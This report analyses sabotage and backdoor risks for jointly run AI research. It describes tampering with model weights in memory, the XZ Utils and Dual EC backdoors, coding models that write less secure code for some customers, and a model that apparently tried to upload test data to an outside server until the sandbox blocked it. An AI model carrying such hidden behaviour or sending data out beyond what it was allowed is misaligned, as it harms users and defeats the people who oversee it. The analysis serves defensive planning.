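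A running model's weights are in the computer's memory, where other devices in the server may be able to reach them. Eclypsium tested an attack on these weights using an Nvidia computing platform. The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either the data processing unit, a small computer that handles a server's network traffic and other support tasks, or the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators control the server remotely. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change the machine's memory, including the weights. Eclypsium told CNN that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

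The attack also requires certain protections to be off. An Nvidia spokesperson said that strong controls on memory access can block it, and that the company found nothing new to the industry. Eclypsium replied that the effect of such controls "depends on how they are configured and used". Garland (2026) writes in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, on Eclypsium's website, that Nvidia partnered with Eclypsium on the demonstration.

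For a research project, the less dramatic examples may be more worrying. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes the report's warning that a subtle change could push a model towards "selecting an unsafe dependency", meaning a dangerous piece of outside software. A programmer would find this harder to recognise as an attack than bad advice about chest pain.

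Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the danger it describes, so its findings need independent confirmation. Two hardware security experts reviewed them for CNN and considered them credible. One of the experts, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as other attacks in which a device writes directly to a computer's memory. His comment supports both Eclypsium's claim that the attack works and Nvidia's claim that it is not new. But the experts did not repeat the demonstration, and CNN does not report how often the attack succeeds.

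In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael describe a closely related attack. They got past the start-up protection on an Nvidia data processing unit, installed malicious start-up software, and showed how to attack the host server's memory from there. Lyakhov works at Eclypsium, so the paper adds technical detail but isn't independent confirmation.

Researchers at the University of Toronto independently developed a different memory attack, GPUHammer, which flips single bits in a GPU's memory. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reports that one flipped bit in a weight could greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Computers store a weight as a set of digits and an exponent that sets its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's leading bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Nvidia confirmed the problem, according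 to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*. GPUHammer sabotaged the model by ruining its performance, whereas Eclypsium steered a model towards particular answers.

### How hard the access is to get

Management controllers run below the server's operating system, where most security software can't monitor them. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 of them reachable from the public internet. About two-thirds gave out data that an attacker could use to guess a password, without requiring a login.

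A research partner would usually start inside the project's network, where security may be worse. In August 2026, security researcher HD Moore disclosed 123 vulnerabilities in controllers from eight vendors. Before this work, an attacker could get into roughly 12 per cent of the controllers on internal networks without cracking a password. The new vulnerabilities raised that share to about a third, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*.

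Eclypsium's attack also depends on the memory protections, so it would not necessarily work on a third of all servers. Moore's sample came from customers of runZero, the company he co-founded, and their systems may not resemble research clusters. Organizations other than security vendors have also found such weaknesses. Nvidia reports that its own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in management controllers and developed nine working attacks.

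### A research cluster run by several countries

Suppose three countries share a cluster for AI safety research. Country A hosts and administers it, a company in country B built the servers and writes their firmware, and researchers from country C want to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The researchers bring their own code, test questions and model weights.

An administrator from A could change the weights in memory when the test begins and restore them when it ends. C's code would be untouched, and the weights file would still match the digital fingerprint that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, because the fingerprint covers the stored copy. C might conclude that a dangerous model was safe, or abandon a safety method that worked.

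| Possible attacker | What it controls | How it could corrupt C's test | What C could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's administrators | Settings, management controllers and logs | Change weights in memory during the test | Repeat part of the test on its own computers |
| B's server company | Firmware and its updates | Send an update that alters results | Ask for firmware that all partners have examined |
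| Another research team | Its own programs, perhaps on the same GPU | Flip bits in the memory that holds C's weights | Use GPUs that nobody else can use at the same time |
| The chip's designer or foundry | The circuits | Add a trojan that changes certain outputs | Repeat part of the test on another maker's chips |

By default, the processor on an Nvidia BlueField data processing unit controls the network card, and all communication with the host server passes through it, according to Nvidia's manual. Whoever administers these units therefore controls each host server's connection to the network, even if another partner administers the servers.

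Wiping a server between projects may not remove malicious firmware. Binarly, another security company, describes flaws in Supermicro management controllers that let attackers install firmware that can survive the usual preparation of a server for its next user. If A's researchers installed such firmware on a shared machine, it could still be there when C used the machine next.

C could ask for processors that encrypt its data in memory and issue attestations, which are signed statements about the software they are running. These processors are meant to protect users from the machine's operator. But ETH Zurich researchers found a flaw in AMD's server processors that could let a malicious cloud provider read encrypted memory and forge attestations, according to *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* in The New Indian Express. AMD has issued patches, but on the shared cluster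 C would depend on A's administrators to install them.

Checking all the software on the cluster would be no easier. Developers train language models with a large and fast-changing collection of programs. Lee, Drean and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and two American universities, consider it almost impossible for the data's owners to establish trust in these programs on outsourced machines.

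Repeating part of the work elsewhere requires less trust in the cluster. Suppose tampering changed 10 of the model's 1,000 answers, and C reruns 200 randomly chosen questions on its own computers. The chance that at least one of them had an altered answer is about 89 per cent. C would have to switch off the randomness that language models normally use to choose words, and allow for small differences in how chips round numbers. C may have no other computer large enough for a training run that needs the whole cluster.

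A mismatch would still not identify the culprit. A's administrators, B's firmware and a faulty memory chip could all produce the same wrong answer, and A keeps the logs. Amgain and colleagues expect the same difficulty with hardware trojans, whose effects can look like a random fault. Deterrence depends on identifying the culprit as well as finding the tampering, so keeping copies of the management logs where A cannot alter them could deter an attack as much as another scan of the machines.

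## Documented sabotage of shared software, standards and research

In a laboratory experiment, the attacker starts with the access the attack needs. Real cases show how people obtained that access, how long an altered component stayed in use, and whether anyone could identify the culprit. Most of the well-documented cases come from outside AI, but they involved roles that also exist in joint AI projects, such as software maintainer, author of a technical standard, or intern.

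### XZ Utils: from first contribution to control

XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that many versions of Linux depend on. Lasse Collin had maintained it since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a small, harmless change. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how Tan gained control of much of the project over the next two years.

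Collin accepted Tan's first code in February 2022. In April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was taking too long to accept Tan's changes, although he had already accepted four of them. Someone called Dennis Ens joined in, and both urged Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that poor health and other matters limited what he could do. By the end of June he was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

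Many of the email addresses behind this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases. They were probably fakes created to pressure Collin, but nobody has proved who controlled them.

By the end of 2022, Tan could add code without anyone's approval. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) dates Tan's first official release of the program to that December, while *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates it to March 2023. Most of Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which built a steady record of contributions and attracted little scrutiny. Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and announced new versions.

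Some of this helpful work gave Tan more control. Tan became a contact for bug reports, including those from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs, so an early warning about the backdoor might have gone to the person who planted it.

### What Tan altered

Tan's target was OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ, but several versions of Linux had modified it to work with a system component that did, so XZ's code ran inside the login program. OpenSSH's developers had no reason to check a compression program maintained by one volunteer.

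The attack had two parts. In February 2024, Tan added malicious code to the shared repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that extracted this code and built it into XZ was only in the release package, the bundle of files that Linux distributors download, so someone who read every line in the repository would not have seen it. Each part was harmless by itself, as in the backdoor that Amgain and colleagues split between a model and a chip.

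The finished backdoor let anyone with a particular private key run commands on a server without logging in. Ordinary login attempts could not set it off, just as random inputs cannot set off the signature backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe for AI models. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that the script ran only when someone was building a package for certain kinds of Linux. The backdoor also stayed inactive under some tools for examining running software.

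That month a small typing error disabled Landlock, a security feature that the XZ program could use. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* attributes the error to Tan, but the project's records list Collin as having added it to the repository. Collin later reviewed the records and found no sign of forgery, according to his project's website (Tukaani, 2024). He may therefore have missed the mistake. Nobody would have recognised it as sabotage if the backdoor had not been discovered.

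### How the XZ backdoor came to light

Tan released the first version with the backdoor on 24 February 2024, and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, added it to its development edition two days later. On 4 March, testers of Red Hat's versions of Linux began seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan published a false explanation and then repaired the backdoor, claiming to have regenerated the test files so that others could reproduce them.

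Tan was also running out of time. On 29 February, another developer had proposed that the system component stop loading XZ automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce such dependencies. The component's maintainers accepted the proposal on 5 March. The change would have defeated the attack in later versions of Linux, though its author apparently did not know of any attack. Later that month, Tan and several unfamiliar accounts pressed distributors to adopt the repaired backdoor.

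Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed that logins on a test system were using too much computing power. He measured 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the backdoored version and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen the Valgrind errors. He first suspected Debian's copy of the program, then traced the problem to the original project and warned distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the first malicious release.

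Few distributors had put the backdoored versions into finished products by then. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They say Tan was involved for 2.6 years, although their start and end dates are about 2.4 years apart. They collected 1,020 of the project's commits (recorded changes), and investigators confirmed eight malicious ones.

Freund found the backdoor because it was slow, not because he was carrying out a security inspection. A faster version might have reached servers around the world. The case is therefore weak evidence that open code is safe because anyone can read it, though open code did let Freund trace the cause once he was suspicious.

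### Who Jia Tan was

The digital signatures on the malicious releases show that they came from Tan's account. Freund considered whether someone had hacked the account, but thought this less likely because Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. GitHub, which hosted the project, suspended the accounts of both Tan and Collin, an honest maintainer, who lost access to his project there while he was investigating what had happened. GitHub restored Collin's account on 2 April.

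Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the account, and FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) still describes the attacker as unknown. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) infers from the skill and patience of the operation that a state was responsible. This is plausible, since few criminals would work unpaid for two years before an attack, but it does not show which state.

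People also looked for clues in the time zones attached to Tan's changes. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, Colomar (2024) corrected his analysis after realising that some of the times had probably come from Collin's work, which Tan had reorganised. Collin also gave ordinary explanations for the odd time zones.

The XZ records show with near certainty which account was responsible, but the person behind it used a false name and so risked almost no penalty. An institute that checks the legal identity of everyone who can change its code would have a better chance of punishing such an attacker than a volunteer project that knows its contributors only by email.

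### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness in an international standard

A government can also influence other people's software by helping to write the standard that the software follows. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess, which computers usually produce with a pseudorandom number generator. The generator turns a little true randomness into a long series of numbers. In June 2006, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard containing four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC.

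In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace the random number generator of that name to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The NSA had influence because it had expertise that its partner, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lacked. The standard named two NIST employees as its authors. One of them, John Kelsey, had written in a draft that he had reached the limit of his competence and asked for someone with more mathematical knowledge, perhaps from the NSA, to check the text.

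Dual EC had already become an international standard by then. In 2003, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was preparing its own standard for random numbers, and 19 of the 24 voting countries approved the draft. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* (2014) notes that it is unclear whether the ISO committee knew who had designed the generator.

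The weakness comes from two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s, and calculates its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP.

Suppose the designer chose the points so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. Anyone who knows d can take an output and calculate

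d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

Multiplying an output by d gives the designer the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output. For example, with ordinary numbers, if Q is 5 and d is 7, then P is 5 times 7, or 35. When the secret number s is 3, the output is 3 times 5, or 15, and the next secret is 3 times 35, or 105. The designer can get the same 105 by multiplying the output, 15, by 7. Anyone could find d in this example by dividing 35 by 5, but on the curve that division is too hard for anyone who did not choose the points. The real generator hides 16 bits of each output, but the designer can try all 65,536 possibilities.

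In October 2004, Kelsey asked where Q had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that the NSA had rejected a way of choosing Q that would have made d much harder to know, and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea in public. The final standard explained how users could generate their own points but advised against it, and products had to use the NSA's points to receive official certification.

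In August 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor in the Dual EC random number generator. NIST kept the generator in its standard because it had no evidence that anyone possessed the secret number needed to exploit it. Dual EC remained the default generator in a widely sold software library from RSA Security. Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default.

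In September 2013, *The New York Times* and other newspapers reported on classified memos, leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST immediately advised against using Dual EC and announced its removal from the draft of a revised standard the following April (NIST, 2014). The generator had been in NIST's standard for more than seven years, six of them after the public warning. According to NIST, experts who advised its oversight committee blamed procedural weaknesses for the generator's inclusion despite known concerns.

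Whoever chose the points could provably have kept a key, d. According to Kelsey's slides from December 2013, the points came from the generator's designers at the NSA. The evidence that the agency intended a backdoor is mainly the newspapers' accounts of the memos and Johnson's email. There is no public evidence that the NSA kept d or used it against anyone, because d has never become public.

Bernstein and colleagues took part in tests that replaced the standard points with points whose key the testers knew. With one version of RSA's library, a small computing cluster broke into an encrypted connection in less than three seconds. With another version, breaking in took up to 64 minutes. The tests show that someone holding the key could have used the backdoor, but not whether anyone did.

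Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency had wanted the generator for its own use and had been happy for others to choose different points. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, but it shows how difficult it can be to prove sabotage of a standard, since a designer can always offer an innocent reason for a suspicious choice.

Dual EC is the closest of these cases to the "verification backdoor" that Bucknall and colleagues fear. Several countries adopted a security tool through a joint process, and one of them had supplied numbers whose origin the others could not check. If the committee had generated the numbers together by a public method, no single member would have known the key.

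### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send a few changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each change appeared to fix a small fault but could create a security weakness, and the researchers wanted to find out whether reviewers would notice. They needed no special access, because anyone can propose a change to the kernel.

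After an investigation, the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reported in May 2021 that the Linux kernel's maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed changes that researchers had sent under false names. Responsibility was clear because the researchers had described the experiment in a paper, which they later withdrew.

The dispute escalated in April 2021, when Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, received more doubtful changes from the university. He banned its contributions and called for a review of its earlier ones. Developers re-examined 435 changes. Most were sound, but 39 were incorrect, including many that others had already fixed.

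About one change in 11 contained an error. If ordinary contributions contain errors this often, a flaw alone is weak evidence of sabotage. The experiment was too small to show how often reviewers catch malicious code, and the researchers who ran it had less time and motivation than Jia Tan.

### Sabotage accusations at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. The intern had legitimate access through working for the company. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial models. It also rejected online claims that the incident had involved more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars.

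Anonymous posts gave technical details of the alleged attack, but ByteDance did not confirm them in its announcement or explain how colleagues discovered the interference or how long it had lasted. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that the company was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million).

The intern's dismissal is established, but the company's account of what the intern did is an allegation, which a lawsuit does not prove. If the allegation is true, this is the most direct example of sabotage in AI research in this section, and it required neither a foreign state nor a hidden trigger. Researchers expect some training runs to fail, so a team member who sabotages them can go undetected for a while.

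### LiteLLM: an attack through a security tool

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. LiteLLM's developers believed that the attackers had stolen the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically and that someone had already compromised. Unlike Jia Tan, the attackers had not worked their way into the project they sabotaged.

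The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched computers for passwords and access keys and sent what they found to the attackers. The Python Package Index, which distributes LiteLLM, blocked these versions within hours. A developer discovered the attack because a programming mistake in the malicious code used up his computer's memory. LiteLLM was on his computer only because it had come with another tool.

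Security companies linked the attack to a group calling itself TeamPCP because of similarities with the Trivy compromise. This attribution is only probable and does not identify individuals. The attackers aimed to steal, and there is no public sign that they altered any models. But attackers can use stolen keys to enter the servers where institutes store models and data, so such a theft could be the first step towards planting a backdoor.

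### The American embassy in Moscow

Soviet contractors began building a new American embassy in Moscow in 1979, under an agreement between the two governments. They cast many of the concrete parts off site, where American inspectors could not watch. American investigators later found listening devices built into the structure. The United States stopped the work in 1985 and eventually replaced the upper floors using its own workers. The building opened in 2000.

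Soviet responsibility is unusually well established because in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, the head of its security service, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador plans of the embassy's listening system. Although the embassy was not a research project, the case shows what one state did when a rival let that state's contractors make parts out of sight. American inspectors controlled the finished site but still could not remove the devices without taking down part of the building.

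### Comparing the cases

| Case | How the attacker gained access | What changed | Time in place | How it came to light | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | More than two years of useful work under a false name | Hidden login access added to a release | 33 days | An engineer noticed slow logins | Account proven; person unknown; state involvement inferred |
| Dual EC | Expert role in writing standards | Fixed values that could have a secret key | More than seven years in NIST's standard | Researchers warned of it in 2007; leaked memos followed in 2013 | NSA origin documented; intent reported from leaked memos; use unproven |
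| Minnesota patches | Open submissions under false names | Flawed changes proposed | Reviewers accepted none | The researchers described them in a paper | Admitted |
| ByteDance | Internship | Interference with model training, according to the company | Not made public | Not made public | Company accusation and court claim |
| LiteLLM | Stolen publishing credentials | Code that stole passwords and keys | Hours | A developer's computer ran out of memory | Group inferred from similar attacks |
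| Moscow embassy | Construction contract | Listening devices built into the structure | Until the United States replaced the upper floors | American inspections | Confirmed by the Soviet security service |

Jia Tan, the NSA's experts, the ByteDance intern and the Soviet contractors all got their access through ordinary work, at least some of which was useful. A joint project has to give its members this kind of access, so it can't treat every use of it as suspicious.

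The attackers who altered XZ and LiteLLM were caught partly because their code was poorly written and tested. Freund noticed a half-second delay caused by the XZ backdoor, and LiteLLM's malware crashed a computer. A change to a model's weights might leave no such sign, because the altered model can run at the same speed and use the same amount of memory as the original.

Cryptographers described the flaw in Dual EC six years before NIST advised people to stop using it. They could show that a backdoor was possible, but NIST wanted evidence that someone held the key. Partners who require proof of malicious intent before replacing a component may leave a backdoor in place for years after an expert has found it.

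### No confirmed case in joint AI research

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state planting a backdoor through a joint AI research project. Confirmation here means an official admission, a court's finding, or technical evidence that ties the backdoor to a state. Dual EC involved a state and a joint process, but it was not an AI project. The ByteDance accusation does concern AI research, though it involves neither a state nor an outside partner.

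Such an attack may still have happened. Banerjee notes that victims are reluctant to admit to one. Intelligence services classify what they find, and institutions may settle disputes privately. A report in a local newspaper or a court file may also go unnoticed abroad. Some victims may have recorded sabotage as a failed experiment and not investigated further.

A case becomes public only if someone discovers the backdoor, connects it to a state and then reveals it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 50, 40 and 50 per cent. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then

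0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

If ten states had carried out one such attack each, the probability that none had become public would be

(1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If each successful attack had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of ten attacks became public. If each had a 50 per cent chance, the probability would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The 10 and 50 per cent figures are invented, and nobody knows the real one. Without it, the lack of confirmed cases could mean either that the danger does not exist or that victims rarely uncover or report attacks.

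The known cases are not enough to calculate a rate of attack either, because that requires the total number of attacks, including undiscovered ones, and the number of joint projects that could have been attacked. The six cases were chosen because they left good records, and they over-represent clumsy attackers, insiders whose employers went public, and secrets that leaked or that a collapsing government gave away.

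Schneier on Security argues that XZ was probably not the only attempt of its kind and that others have succeeded, because its discovery depended on so much luck. This suspicion is reasonable, but when discovery depends on luck, no one can say how many others there were.

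## Alleged backdoors in AI products used across borders

American and Chinese organisations have accused each other's companies of hiding functions in AI products. The users of these products did not help to build them, but they face the same question as partners who find something odd in a shared component. Both must work out whether someone planted a function or whether the oddity is an ordinary flaw, a bias that training produced by accident, or a security feature that the developer did not disclose.

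### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

Qwen3-Coder is a coding model that the Chinese company Alibaba released with public weights. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test of the model by Hirundo, a company that sells a method for removing unwanted behaviour from AI models. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build a web service where people sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the phrase that said who the service was for.

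| Customer in the prompt | Apps from each model |
|---|---|
| None, or a football fan club | 190 each |
| US defence contractor | 190 |
| Chinese defence contractor | 190 |
| Hong Kong democracy group | 190 |
| US contractor, no customer or fan club, with an added instruction to write secure code | 70 each |

Hirundo tested 1,160 apps written by the original model and 1,160 written by a version that Hirundo had edited. The task came from *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a set of 392 tasks that test whether models can write working and secure server programs. Hirundo ran each app, tried ready-made attacks on it, and counted it as hackable if at least one attack worked.

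By that count, 70 per cent of the apps for the American contractor and 59 per cent of those for the Chinese one were hackable, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026). Hirundo's claim that the American apps were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable comes from dividing 70 by 59, which gives about 1.19. The difference is 11 percentage points.

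If the percentages cover all 190 apps for each customer, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. Hirundo's other two headline results use different comparisons. Apps for the Hong Kong group were 28 per cent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets, a narrower measure than being hackable. With the security instruction, the American contractor's apps were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's. Having several customers and two measures to choose from gives a researcher more opportunities to find a large gap by chance.

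The 59 per cent is not suspicious in itself. BaxBench's attacks succeed on about half of the correct programs that language models write, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), and Hirundo also counted apps that ran but might have failed BaxBench's full functional tests. In a test of American coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 26 of 30 sets of code changes contained at least one vulnerability, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) traces such errors to insecure code in the public data that models learn from. Only the gap between customers could therefore be evidence of something unusual.

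Luria says the study proves that the vulnerability is in the model's weights. Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt, so the gap almost certainly came from the weights. Hirundo learned more by editing the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, which made all three gaps disappear. This suggests a link between the model's political training and its worse code. But Hirundo tested only one edited version, so an edit unrelated to politics might have had the same effect. Neither result explains why Alibaba's training produced the gap.

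Alibaba does not appear to have replied to the study. When it launched a newer model, Qwen4-Max, in November, it said training had included security checks to reduce vulnerabilities in code, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in challenge to US rivals*.

### Earlier tests of Chinese models

A year earlier, the American security company CrowdStrike had tested DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model with public weights. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each paired in turn with 121 descriptions of the customer. CrowdStrike sent every combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 requests.

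Without a description, 19 per cent of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 per cent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 per cent. If none of the 121 descriptions had any effect, about six would still have passed the usual 5 per cent test for statistical significance. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code less secure.

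An AI judge scored the programs and was right about 91 per cent of the time on a sample of 85 that a person also scored. Its mistakes would matter most if words such as "Tibet" in a program's text affected the judge's score. Hirundo avoided this problem by attacking apps while they ran.

*What's in America's Code?*, by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for defence agencies, reports tests from May 2026. The Chinese model Qwen3-Coder's code for an administration program had 130 per cent more vulnerabilities when the prompt named a US federal agency as the customer than when it named no customer. Two other Chinese models had increases of 5 and 20 per cent, and a fourth, Kimi K2.5, had no increase. The American model Claude Opus 4.6 had 18 per cent fewer vulnerabilities when the agency was named.

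The 130 per cent cannot be compared directly with Hirundo's 19 per cent. Booz Allen measured how many flaws the code contained, which can more than double, while Hirundo measured the share of apps that at least one attack broke into, and a share of 59 per cent cannot double. Booz Allen's figure may also rest on 15 or fewer programs for each prompt, because it repeated each test at most 15 times. It scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals.

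| Study | Model | How it judged the code | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | DeepSeek-R1 | AI judge | Tibetan control system and no customer | 27.2% and 19% vulnerable |
| Booz Allen | Qwen3-Coder | Several scoring methods | US federal agency and no customer | 130% more vulnerabilities |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | Working attacks | US and Chinese contractors | 70% and 59% hackable |

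### From worse code to intent

All three studies give some evidence that naming a customer can change the quality of a model's code. Luria calls the two earlier ones "early evidence of backdoors", a stronger claim than either study makes. Booz Allen writes that the models generated no backdoors, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) notes that its evidence does not establish deliberate insertion. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code.

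CrowdStrike instead suggests that the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model for one purpose makes it behave badly elsewhere. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training a model to comply might teach it to associate Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something bad, and it might then write worse code when a prompt mentions them. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. Its head of counter adversary operations, Adam Meyers, still called the behaviour a serious supply chain threat, according to Cyber Daily. Both views can be correct, because insecure code endangers customers whatever the developer intended.

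There is better evidence for political training than for planted flaws. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its written reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's online filters, so the refusals came from the model's weights. But political training does not always make code worse. Kimi K2.5 refused 32 per cent of the politically sensitive tasks in Booz Allen's tests, yet still wrote equally secure code for an American agency.

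Booz Allen also gave the models matching tasks about China and Russia. It says the Chinese models refused the tasks about China "in all cases" and accepted those about Russia. This conflicts with the average refusal rates it reports for tasks related to China, which ranged from 8 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80 per cent for MiniMax M2.5.

The small size of the Qwen3-Coder gap also makes a deliberate backdoor less likely. When researchers plant backdoors in laboratory models, the resulting behaviour is usually common with the trigger and almost absent without it. Here, most of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable too. An attacker would also still have to find the flaw in each app before someone else did. However, a state that wanted to deny responsibility might prefer a small effect that looks like a training accident.

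A model may try to send data abroad without anyone having planted a backdoor in it. In October 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere reported that a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a short test text to a server in Beijing during a security exercise, but the isolated test environment blocked it. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that outside researchers suspected the model had picked up the habit in training. It could have learned to send files to Alibaba's servers if Alibaba's practice exercises routinely stored files there. Critics also said that Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete, and had not measured how often it tried such uploads unprompted. Cohere, which may compete with Alibaba, later published the raw records. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really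 hard to assign intention or motivation".

### The hidden check in Claude Code

Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, contained a deliberately hidden function. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a developer using the name LegitMichel777 wrote on Reddit on 30 June 2026 that the tool had been secretly checking for users with links to China since a version released on 2 April. Another developer, known as Thereallo, also took the program apart and described the check.

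The check ran only if a user had redirected the tool's requests through an address other than Anthropic's. It looked for a Chinese time zone on the computer and compared the address with a hidden list. The list had 147 entries, including Chinese technology companies and services that relay requests to Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic回应Claude Code暗藏代码检测中国用户* (2026). The tool then recorded the result in the line that gives the model today's date, by changing the date's punctuation and using one of four almost identical apostrophes. With two date formats and four apostrophes, the mark had eight possible values, which is enough to sort users into groups but not to copy their files.

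Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar confirmed the check the next day. He called it an experiment, launched in March to combat unauthorised account resale and distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic does not offer its models in China and had accused several Chinese companies of distillation. Shihipar said the team now had stronger protections and would remove the check in the next release. *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码* (屠, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not dispute the developers' technical findings or explain why it had kept the check secret.

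In July, China's National Vulnerability Database, run by the country's industry ministry, warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code. It said that versions from April to June sent sensitive information to remote servers without users' consent, and the ministry advised users to uninstall the tool or upgrade. *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, rejects Anthropic's explanation and asks why, if the company only wanted to prevent abuse, it did not tell users openly.

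Thereallo's analysis supports part of each account. Xakep's *Claude Code скрыто отслеживал пользователей из Китая* (2026) reports that Thereallo found no malicious action and noted that the check never ran for most users. Anyone could avoid detection by changing the time zone or the address, so the check was most likely to catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate settings. Thereallo still compared it to spyware and called it a serious breach of trust. LegitMichel777 warned that a tool able to read files and run commands could hide much worse functions, although this is a hypothetical risk rather than a finding about this check.

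The Chinese warning was therefore right that the tool sent information secretly. Its use of "backdoor" is harder to justify, because neither developer found a hidden way to enter or control a user's computer. Analyzing the program on a user's computer cannot show whether Anthropic treated marked requests differently on its own servers, but there is no public evidence that it did.

A joint project could have a similar dispute if one partner put an undisclosed check for theft into shared code. The other partner would find a deliberately hidden function that reported on its staff, and would have to decide whether to believe that it was meant to detect theft. Disclosing the check beforehand would avoid most of this problem but would make the check easier to evade.

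### China's questions about Nvidia's H20

The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip is harder to assess because nobody has publicly identified a suspicious function in it. The H20 is a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip and provide documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely.

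Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post a few days later, it also denied that they contained kill switches or spyware, and argued that such features would give hackers a way to attack the chips.

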